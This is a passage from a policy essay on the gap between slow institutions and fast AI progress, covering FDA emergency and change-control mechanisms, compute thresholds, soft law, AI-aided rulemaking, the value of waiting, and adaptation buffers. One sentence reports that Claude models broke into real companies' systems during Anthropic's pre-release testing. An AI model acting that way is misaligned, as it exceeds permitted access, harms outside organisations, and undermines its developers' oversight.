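Members can also go beyond what their own legislatures have accepted. They settled exemptions for methyl bromide, a pesticide, through less formal "decisions". They deadlocked in November 2003 and needed an extra meeting the following March to allow the United States 8,942 metric tons for sixteen kinds of use. An environmental group then sued the EPA for ignoring conditions in those decisions. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2006), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled that the decisions were not American law. Congress had agreed by statute to accept future adjustments,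 but not these decisions, and the court saw serious constitutional problems in letting an international body make law for the United States.

### Emergency authorisation

In 2004, long before the Covid-19 pandemic, Congress gave the FDA its modern power to authorise unapproved medicines in an emergency. Pfizer and BioNTech began the main trial of their vaccine on 27 July 2020. They applied for emergency authorisation on 20 November and received it three weeks later, on 11 December. Full approval followed in August 2021.

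The emergency power shortened only the last stage. Companies saved much more time by running stages of development at the same time and by making doses at governments' expense before they had results. The FDA still kept a demanding standard of evidence. More than 43,000 people took part in the trial, and in October 2020 the agency told companies to follow at least half of their participants for two months after the final dose.

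Monitoring after authorisation found a harm that the trials were too small to detect. The FDA authorised Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in February 2021. On 13 April officials recommended a pause after finding six cases of a rare and dangerous kind of blood clot among about 6.8 million doses, and they lifted it ten days later. About 20,000 people had received the vaccine in the main trial, too few to reveal a harm of roughly one in a million even if regulators had waited longer for the same trial.

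The FDA made a worse decision when it had less evidence. It authorised hydroxychloroquine for some Covid-19 patients on 28 March 2020 and withdrew the authorisation on 15 June, after concluding that the drug was unlikely to work.

Emergency powers to restrict something face stronger resistance than powers to permit it. On 5 November 2021 OSHA, the workplace safety regulator, issued an emergency standard requiring large employers to have their workers vaccinated or regularly tested. The Supreme Court blocked it ten weeks later because Congress had not clearly given the agency that power. An emergency order to withdraw an AI model would be closer to this case than to the emergency authorization of vaccines, since the developer would have the motive and the money to sue.

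### Approving changes before anyone makes them

Developers can improve medical AI software every few months, unlike most drugs, but a significant change normally requires a new submission to the FDA. The agency addresses this with the predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and what effects they might have. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new submission.

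A lung diagnostic called Fibresolve shows how this works. The FDA authorised the first version, which reads chest scans, in 2024. The second version also uses a patient's age, sex and lung capacity. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of both versions on the same 300 patients. The plan required evidence that the new version was no more than ten percentage points worse. The new version detected 44.6% of the patients with the disease, compared with 41.0% for the old one, and gave slightly fewer false alarms. These differences are small enough to be due to chance, and the company that sells Fibresolve took part in the study.

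The ten-point margin would be risky on its own. If a company compared each version only with the last, five updates could each lose five points and still pass, for a total loss of 25 points. Fibresolve's plan guards against this by also requiring every version to meet the original device's minimum standards.

The FDA took about five years to set up this shortcut. It published a discussion paper in 2019. Congress authorized the shortcut in a December 2022 law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The FDA then issued draft guidance in April 2023 and final guidance in December 2024, according to its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024).

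Few companies use predetermined change control plans. Of 794 AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025, only 43 (5.4%) had one, according to *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans* (Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues, 2026), as reported in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026). Only 72% of the plans publicly reported all four elements that the FDA recommends. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* gives a higher share for 2024 alone, 28 of 168 devices (17%), probably because it used a different list. By either count, most manufacturers still go back to the FDA or leave their software as it is, and nobody has established why.

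Plans also depend on somebody noticing when an update goes wrong. *AEGIS*, a proposal for monitoring medical AI, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events does not capture a slow decline in accuracy, because such a decline is not a reportable event. A plan can cover only changes that the manufacturer foresaw, so it suits a program with one job much better than a general-purpose model whose new abilities often surprise its developer.

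### Triggers, and why compute thresholds age

Lawmakers can also agree now on a duty that starts when a measurement crosses a set threshold, so that the bargaining is over before the duty is needed. AI laws mostly use the computation used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic steps of computer arithmetic. The EU's AI Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵ FLOP. President Biden's executive order, since revoked, required reports above 10²⁶. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that neither attaches any duty to the computation a model uses after training.

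By a common approximation, training a model takes 6ND floating-point operations (FLOP), where N is the number of adjustable values in the model and D is the number of tokens, or pieces of text, it is trained on. A model with 100 billion values and 10 trillion training tokens takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU's threshold. Each token it later writes takes about 2N FLOP, or 2 × 10¹¹. If the developer lets the model write a million tokens of reasoning before each answer instead of a thousand, each answer takes about a thousand times as much computation. The model may then solve much harder problems, but its training total is still 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

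Repeated attempts have a similar effect. If a model has probability p of solving a problem, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the chance is 64% after 20 attempts and more than 99% after 100. This helps only if something can pick out the right answer, as automatic tests often can for software.

Ansari suggests that a model that answers immediately might need 10²⁶ FLOP of training to gain an ability that a model doing more work per answer could gain with only 10²⁴. These numbers are illustrative, but Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after a model's initial training, including having it do more work per answer.

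Training also becomes more efficient. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every eight months, an ability that took 10²⁵ FLOP would take an eighth of that two years later. A fixed threshold can therefore miss capable models, while cheaper computing would push more unremarkable ones above it.

EU law allows some flexibility. The Commission can change the training threshold without a new law, much as members of the Montreal Protocol can adjust it, and can designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or reach. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful as a first filter.

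Another option is to base the trigger on what a model can do. Xavier (2026), in *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, proposes that certain abilities or patterns of incidents should automatically bring in stricter access controls, independent review or suspension, but has not tested the scheme. But a model's score depends on how the test is run, so developers would have good reason to argue about the set-up. For example, a trigger at 90% on ARC-AGI-3 would have covered GPT-6.2 Astra on the set-up adapted to OpenAI's models, but not on the standard one.

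Governments could also regulate use directly, for example by having cloud companies identify customers who run very large jobs. Ansari examined twenty such measures and found that fifteen already had a technical basis in commercial products. That assessment assumes the company cooperates. None of the measures was adequate against a capable state running its own models, and people who download a model can run it on hardware that no cloud company sees. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes much more on privacy than counting training runs.

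### Voluntary standards

Companies and professions can agree on standards without waiting for a legislature. Lawyers call these standards *soft law* when nobody can enforce them directly. Gary Marchant, who helped to popularise the pacing problem, defends them in the Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021). He recalls people insisting fifteen years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology, yet the United States still had no law specific to it when he wrote.

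His own evidence shows the weakness of the approach. He and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 soft-law programmes on AI and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that they delivered what they promised. The review examined the programmes' design and not their effects, so it doesn't show that people ignored those programmes, but outsiders had no obvious way to tell whether they were followed.

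Marchant found that programmes work better when people consider them legitimate and somebody can enforce them indirectly. Leading journals, for instance, won't publish stem-cell research unless the scientists show that they followed agreed standards. In the tipping-point model, this refusal acts like a fine on those who keep to the old norm. Insurers can have the same effect by refusing to cover companies that ignore a standard, and courts can treat a well-established standard as the level of care they expect.

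These pressures are weakest where a standard costs companies money. Marchant's example is asking them not to use AI to manipulate people. A company that gives up a profitable practice loses out to competitors that keep it, so the more profit a voluntary standard takes away, the less likely companies are to follow it.

### Making institutions look again

How quickly an institution responds depends partly on how often someone has to reconsider its rules. The London adjustments to the Montreal Protocol set 2000 as the end date for CFCs and required members to meet again in 1992 to review the schedule, with the aim of speeding it up. In November of that year, members moved the date to the end of 1995, according to the EPA's *Accelerated Phaseout of Ozone-Depleting Chemicals* (1992). The review had a stated direction, and President Bush had already promised to meet the earlier date in the United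 States. A review with neither a stated direction nor a prior political commitment can produce a report and leave the rules unchanged.

An expiry date puts more pressure on legislators because the rule lapses unless they act. Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the USA Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005, but the deadline produced little revision at first. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending the other two, which lapsed in March 2020 when legislators couldn't agree on reforms. If an AI safety rule had an expiry date, its opponents could likewise end it just by blocking renewal.

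Regulators can learn faster by supervising small trials. In 2016 Britain's Financial Conduct Authority began letting selected firms try new products on real customers. It accepted 24 of the first 69 applicants, and 18 were ready to test. Trials like these can show early how a product behaves, but a regulator may learn little about careless firms from 18 well-prepared ones. Staff who have spent months helping a firm may also find it hard to refuse it permission afterwards.

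Standing expert bodies save the time of assembling experts for each new problem. More than 100 experts contributed to Bengio and colleagues' report, which appeared in February 2026. It came about thirteen months after the first edition, long enough for three doublings, though the group issued shorter updates in between. Such bodies can shorten the study of a problem but not the argument over what to do. The Montreal members deadlocked over methyl bromide even though two expert groups had already assessed every request.

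Governments can also save time by copying each other's tools. In 2023, American, Canadian and British regulators published shared principles for change plans in medical AI, and the EU's AI Act has a similar exception for changes that a provider defined in advance. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* notes that the Act does not specify how much detail the provider must give. Regulators still have to work out how to apply the copied idea.

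An institution that corrects its rules more often needs more recent information. Xavier recommends reviews every three or six months. If an institution tried to halve its gap every three months using estimates that were eight months old, it would overshoot by more each time. Companies would face rules that alternately tightened and loosened, and some might reasonably wait for the next change instead of complying.

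### AI as an aid to regulators

Governments have started to use AI for the paperwork of rulemaking. In May 2025 British officials first used a tool called Consult on a live consultation, to sort more than 2,000 responses about cosmetic procedures in Scotland into themes. Later that year it took about two hours to sort more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry, and experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. By January 2026 the US Department of Transportation was planning to draft regulations with Google's Gemini, and hoped to take 30 days to get from an idea to a draft ready for White House review.

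Staff still need to check what a model produces. The FDA gave its staff a language model called Elsa in June 2025, and within two months some employees told reporters that it had invented studies. A regulator that relied on an invented study would be making much the same mistake as the lawyers in *Mata*, but the consequences would reach a whole industry.

Even instant drafting and comment analysis would remove only part of the delay. Suppose this work took 20 of the 93 months OSHA needed for an average standard, and AI made it ten times as fast. A standard would still take 75 months, and making the work instantaneous would save only two more.

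AI can also add to officials' work. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on internet regulation, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Many of the fakes were easy to spot because they repeated the same wording. A language model can write millions of comments that are all worded differently, so officials may need AI just to handle comments as well as they did before.

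Monitoring devices already in use may be a better use of AI. The number of AI medical devices with FDA authorisation grew from fewer than 100 in 2018 to more than 1,247 by mid-2025, according to *Scaling medical device regulatory science using large language models*, which uses language models to analyse regulatory documents. Staff can't watch that many products closely. If hospitals shared the data, software could compare each device's diagnoses with patients' later results and detect slow declines in accuracy that incident reports miss. So far, though, most of the evidence is about reading documents faster, and there is little evidence that regulators find failures sooner.

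AI has much less to offer where the delay comes from disagreement. OSHA's silica standard spent more than 14 months at the White House after staff had drafted it. In experiments that Google DeepMind published in 2024, a language model wrote compromise statements for groups discussing divisive political questions, and participants preferred them to human mediators' statements 56% of the time. Such a model might help negotiators find wording they can all accept. But the participants gave up nothing by agreeing, whereas a senator may lose an election and a company may lose its main product. Laws also need people's consent, given through representatives they can remove, and a faster summary of people's views can't replace that consent.

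### When speed is worth the mistakes

Several of these measures save time by relying on the regulated companies, because those companies know the technology best. From 2009, the Federal Aviation Administration let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft on the agency's behalf. Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Investigators found that the agency had not fully understood the plane's flight-control software, partly because Boeing had not made clear how much the software had changed. In 2020, Congress strengthened the agency's control over such delegated work. A regulator that relies on a company's engineers to save time still needs enough experts of its own to recognize their mistakes.

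A rule made quickly is also more likely to be bad, and how much that matters depends on how quickly people can undo it. Suppose a hurried rule takes four months to make and has a 30% chance of being bad, while a careful one takes 24 months and has a 5% chance. Assume that a month under a bad rule does as much harm as a month without any rule.

| Time to replace a bad rule | Expected cost of the hurried rule | Expected cost of the careful rule |
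|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.6 months | 24.6 months |
| 10 years | 40 months | 30 months |

The hurried rule is much better than the slower one if legislators can replace it within a year, but worse if a mistake lasts ten years. With these numbers, the two are equally good when replacement takes about six years and eight months. An expiry date is therefore more useful on a rule officials wrote in a hurry than on one they spent years preparing, even though it gives opponents a chance to block the renewal.

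## Whether the gap is dangerous, harmless or misdescribed

Shortening the delay costs money and leads to mistakes, so it is worth doing only if the delay itself does enough harm. People who accept the same dates disagree about whether it does. Some expect slow institutions to leave society exposed to disaster. Others think that the delay matters little because people adopt technology slowly, that older laws already fill most of the gap, or that waiting produces better rules.

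### Decades of change in a few years

Bengio and colleagues give reasons why the mismatch between slow lawmaking and rapid AI progress could do unusual harm. Products in healthcare, finance and education run on the same few models, so one fault can appear in all of them at once. With older equipment, a regulator might hear about a fault from the first hospital it affected and warn the rest, but a fault in a shared model may reach all the hospitals before the regulator can warn any of them. Developers also know far more than officials about how they trained a model and what went wrong in testing. A developer that delays a release to run more tests may lose customers to a less careful rival.

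William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse expect a much larger mismatch. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they estimate that total human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the intellectual work AI systems can do is growing more than 500 times as fast. Once AI does about as much research as people do, total research effort would grow at close to AI's rate. They think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years.

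To illustrate the effect on institutions, MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 taking place in a decade. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy decides how to answer the Soviet ultimatum in 20 minutes. History would take the same course, only faster, if everything sped up equally, but people would still think, argue and learn at their old speed. They compare this to technology advancing at its normal pace while everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

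In the lag model, an institution that halves its gap every two years is always about 2.9 years behind. If technology advanced ten times as fast, those 2.9 years would contain 29 years of ordinary progress, which would be like governing the technology of 2026 with rules written for 1997. Short procedural delays would also matter more. The FDA has to give at least 15 days' public notice of an advisory committee meeting, and at ten times the speed, those 15 days would bring as much change as five months do now.

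MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that progress would be uneven. Mathematics and computer science could advance very fast, but drug development would still have to wait for trials. A drug regulator might therefore face a much smaller increase in the pace of progress than a software regulator.

It is also uncertain whether progress will accelerate this much. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, work out when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more researchers or computing power. Their condition is:

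R × E × C > 1

R is how fast algorithms improve relative to the growth in research effort. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so R is about 1. C is the number of points a model gains on the Epoch index when algorithms become about 2.7 times as efficient, an estimated 6.5. E is the proportional increase in research effort from each extra point. With these values of R and C, the condition holds if E is above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

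Engineers at Anthropic reported that AI made them about four times as productive, after the company's models had gained 16 points. That is about 9% per point, which makes the product roughly 0.6. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high, so the true product may be lower. But they call their calculation very rough, and they think E has been rising, so an average over the past year and a half could miss a recent increase.

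If progress did become self-sustaining, Cunningham and colleagues think regulators, courts and democratic procedures might fall behind. They add that political elites could use a temporary surge in power to capture those institutions. An institution can still correct a late rule, but that may be impossible if the people the rule should restrain control the institution.

Institutions can also hold the technology back. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. A town council can refuse a building permit without understanding language models. Institutions that adapt slowly can therefore reduce the pace they have to match, at least while AI progress depends on large buildings and a lot of electricity.

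### Whether use matters more than capability

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that people worry too much about the speed of AI development. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they say that AI's benefits and risks arise when people deploy it. Before that, somebody must turn a model into a product, users must learn to work with it, and organisations and laws often have to change. Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates the stages with a new language model, a legal research tool built on it, and many law firms adopting the tool.

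If they are right, rules need to keep up with how people use AI rather than with its capability. If use trails capability by two years, for example, an institution 2.9 years behind the best models is only 0.9 years behind what people are doing with AI.

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI progress to continue, but they expect its effects to be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly, so neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about that. They also reject the idea that self-improving AI would escape these limits, because many of the obstacles lie outside the AI system. Air traffic control, for instance, still relies on mid-20th-century technology despite the obvious drawbacks. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a published conversation with Narayanan, Ajeya Cotra describes another obstacle. Self-driving cars have to fail on real roads before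 their developers can learn from those failures, and people may not want to be the test subjects.

History offers some support for slow adoption. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after their invention. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average of 41 years. The averages for single technologies vary enormously:

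| Technology | Invented | Average adoption lag |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical spindles | 1779 | 117 years |
| Telephone | 1876 | 51 years |
| Car | 1885 | 39 years |
| Solar cells | 1954 | 56 years |
| Electric cars (modern) | 1973 | 37 years |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 years |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 years |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 years |

Newer technologies have generally spread faster, though solar cells took longer than the telephone. Part of the trend comes from the study's end date. The data on 4G stop in 2023, so no country in the study could have taken more than 14 years to adopt it.

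The 45-year average is a poor guide to AI because people can use AI on phones and computers they already own. According to the *World Intellectual Property Report 2026*, from the UN agency WIPO, generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release. Four years later, more than a billion people were using AI. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the forecasting group AI Futures Project also disputes the claim that safety concerns will hold adoption back for decades. Doctors have strong reasons to be cautious, yet the share using AI rose from 38% to 66% in a year.

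A country or a person can start using a technology long before it has much effect. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three.

One possible reason is that models do worse on ordinary work than on tests. METR found that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that pass automatic checks. Narayanan also warns, in the slide deck *AI as Normal Technology*, that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful. But a model that can't replace an employee may still save that person several hours a week.

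So far, the evidence supports Narayanan and Kapoor on productivity and employment. Their argument is much weaker for harms that need only a few users. Suppose one user in ten million wants to commit a mass killing, and AI gives each of them a 1% chance of success. With a billion users, about 100 people would try, and there would be a 63% chance that at least one succeeded. A billion users is only about one person in eight, and most companies might still see no effect on their productivity.

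Computer security is a less hypothetical example. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) mentions an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and drafted fixes for them. An attacker with the same ability wouldn't have to wait for any organisation to adopt AI.

Some harm also comes before deployment. In 2026, Claude models broke into real companies' systems while Anthropic was still testing the models. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits on AI should lie outside the system. Cutting off a model's internet access is one such limit, but Anthropic suspended that access only after the break-ins.

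Slow institutions can still do harm even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right. They think AI's social effects are harder to predict than its capabilities, and they note that the harms of overly agreeable chatbots surprised most observers. So they want policymakers to build resilience and react nimbly to unforeseen problems. On their account, institutions have more time before a capability affects most people, but must respond quickly once it does.

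### Laws that were already there

Sheila Jasanoff, who studies science and law at Harvard, argues that law and technology shape each other from the start, which she calls co-production. She rejects the view that law simply follows technology. In 1980, for example, the US Supreme Court ruled by five votes to four that an inventor could patent a genetically engineered bacterium. The ruling encouraged investment in biotechnology when the industry had hardly any products to sell.

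Copyright law has affected AI in a similar way. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could train its models on books it had bought but had no right to build a library of pirated copies. The company later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. A law decades older than language models thus influenced which data developers could use and at what price.

In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) make the related objection that people who write about the future of AI often treat it as something that will dissolve human institutions and leave only progress. If Jasanoff is right, AI can't stand outside institutions, because patents, contracts and courts helped to produce it.

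Other general laws apply to AI without amendment. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, point out that a company can be liable for a false and damaging statement even if no person wrote it, so courts can extend defamation law to chatbots. When a machine injures someone, courts can ask whether its design was defective, its warnings were adequate and its operator was careless. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, counts more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, in addition to the government's powers to protect consumers and recall products.

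Courts and agencies have applied existing laws to automated systems. In 2023 the tutoring company iTutorGroup paid $365,000 to settle a claim by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission that its software had automatically rejected women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot gave him wrong information about a discount. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

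Other laws applied between ChatGPT's release and the start of the EU's duties for general-purpose models, so the delay measures only how long the EU took to apply duties written specifically for those models.

However, older law can apply to a new situation and still work badly. Accident law applied from the start of industrialisation, but for half a century it didn't suit the new conditions, and it failed the injured workers Ogburn described.

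Bengio and colleagues doubt that liability law is well suited to general-purpose AI. An injured person may be unable to trace the harm to a particular design choice, and the developer, the company that built the application and the user may share responsibility. Courts can also be slow. In February 2023 a job applicant sued Workday, whose software screens applications for many employers, claiming that it discriminated against older people, among others. By May 2025, the judge had only reached the question of whether other applicants could join the age claim.

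### What waiting is worth

Some legal scholars think legislators should usually leave new technology alone. Dickinson, in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), describes a cycle in which people marvel at an invention, then fear it, then regulate it. The resulting laws can protect large companies from competition. For instance, after Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state, and its rival Mastodon said it didn't have the means to comply. Dickinson prefers to let judges adapt general principles case by case, and wants changes in the law to be rare and modest.

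Dickinson and Frazier add that a bad statute is hard to remove because companies build their businesses around it. It can also spread. California's fire-safety rule for furniture became a national standard in practice, and manufacturers filled furniture across the country with flame-retardant chemicals that may be toxic.

Rinehart argues for waiting with an idea from finance, the *real option*, which is the right, but not the obligation, to make an investment later. The option has value because the investor may learn something in the meantime. A regulator that could act now or next year holds a similar option, and gives it up by acting now.

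A small example shows when such an option is worth keeping. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new technology is dangerous. A rule to control it costs 10 units, whether or not the rule is needed. If the technology is dangerous, it does 5 units of harm each year without the rule. Research will establish within a year whether it is dangerous.

Waiting is clearly better than acting now. Acting now costs 10, while waiting has an expected cost of 0.2 × (5 + 10), or 3, because the regulator incurs the costs of the harm and the rule only if the danger is real.

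If a dangerous technology also has a yearly chance, s, of causing an irreversible loss of 1,000, the expected loss from waiting becomes 3 + 200s.

| Yearly chance of irreversible loss, if dangerous | Cost of acting now | Cost of waiting a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 3 |
| 1% | 10 | 5 |
| 3.5% | 10 | 10 |
| 10% | 10 | 23 |

Waiting is no longer worthwhile when s is above 3.5%. At that threshold, the overall chance of disaster during the year is only 0.7%, because the technology is probably harmless.

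The threshold also depends on how much the regulator learns. If research has only a 50% chance of settling the question, and the regulator adopts the rule anyway when it doesn't, the threshold falls to 1.5%. If the regulator would learn nothing by waiting a year, waiting is never worthwhile.

If the danger is growing, slow lawmaking lowers the threshold for acting now even further. Suppose any rule takes three years to come into force. Waiting a year before acting leaves people unprotected in year four as well, when AI will be far more capable than it is today. If the chance of irreversible loss doubles every year, it will be eight times as high by then, so waiting is no longer worthwhile once this year's chance exceeds about 0.4%.

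These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. But they help separate cases that people often lump together when arguing for or against regulation. Waiting makes sense for a rule about chatbots' tone of voice, where mistakes are easy to correct, but much less sense for safeguards against engineered diseases.

Rinehart replies to such worries that, for existential risks, detection matters more than prevention. Detection helps only if there is still time to act afterwards, and it often needs its own rules, such as a duty to report incidents. A reporting duty can leave later choices open while imposing little burden, because it produces information without fixing how anyone must design a model. A regulator can also draft a rule while it waits for evidence, which shortens the delay if the danger proves real.

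Dickinson and Frazier accept temporary statutes for new risks that the common law can't handle. They suggest expiry dates, required reviews and "sunrise clauses", which delay a law until the government can enforce it. A sunrise clause prevents pointless paperwork, but an opponent of the law could keep it from ever taking effect by refusing to fund the regulator.

The argument for waiting also assumes that the evidence will still be relevant when it arrives. Genewein and colleagues think AI could bring a series of transformative changes rather than just one. In that case, regulators who waited for one change to settle might finish studying it when the next is already under way.

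### Slowing AI down or buying time to adapt

Society could also slow AI development. In the lag model, halving the speed of the technology reduces the gap in doublings as much as making the institution respond twice as fast. A temporary pause reduces the gap less. Suppose an institution has settled 8.7 doublings behind and would halve its gap every two years while development is paused. It would be 7.3 doublings behind after a six-month pause and 6.1 behind after a year. Once development resumed at the old speed, the gap would gradually return to 8.7, unless people had used the pause to make the institution faster.

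In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking developers to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. No leading company did so. How much a company gains by slowing down depends on how many others do the same, since a company that slows down alone loses ground to its competitors and gains little safety. Bengio and colleagues describe the same problem between countries.

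AI companies could close the gap by agreeing to slow down together, but competition law generally forbids rivals to agree to limit what they produce. This rule protects customers, because companies could use a safety agreement to keep out competitors or raise prices. But it might also prohibit an agreement that would make everyone safer.

A government could avoid the problem by imposing the same limit on every company, since that would not be an agreement between competitors. But it would face the delays of ordinary lawmaking.

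Other proposals accept that AI will spread and try to reduce the harm it does. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Jamie Bernardi, Gabriel Mukobi and colleagues define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability at a given level of use. People can avoid harmful uses, defend against them or repair the damage without controlling who has the model. If AI makes it easier to break into hospital computers, for example, the police can pursue attackers, software companies can fix flaws sooner, and hospitals can keep backups that let them recover within hours.

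The policy researcher Helen Toner has suggested that society may have time to adapt to a dangerous AI capability before it spreads. When a leading company first reaches the capability, few others can afford to match it, but costs then fall until almost anyone can. Toner calls the time in between an *adaptation buffer* and argues that society should use this period to prepare for the capability to become widespread instead of trying to permanently stop its spread.

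Genewein and colleagues' figures suggest roughly how long a buffer might last. They conservatively estimate that the computing cost of running a fixed AI task falls fourfold each year. At that rate, a task that costs $10 million today would cost about $10,000 in five years. Prices for a given benchmark score have recently fallen faster, by about 13-fold a year on one estimate, which would shorten the buffer to 2.7 years. It could be shorter still if a company publishes a similar model for anyone to download, or if somebody steals one. In late 2026 the best downloadable models were only some months behind the leading ones.

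A buffer helps because an institution can prepare for the leading models while most people still have older ones. With a one-year buffer, the institution that is 2.9 years behind the leading models is only 1.9 years behind the widely available ones. At three doublings a year, that reduces its lag from 8.7 doublings to 5.7, or from a factor of about 400 to about 50.

This works only if officials and defenders learn about the capability at the start of the buffer. If the developer keeps it secret for six months, outsiders lose half of a one-year buffer. Early warning is not enough by itself. A developer can share a list of software flaws within a day, but every hospital still has to install the fixes.
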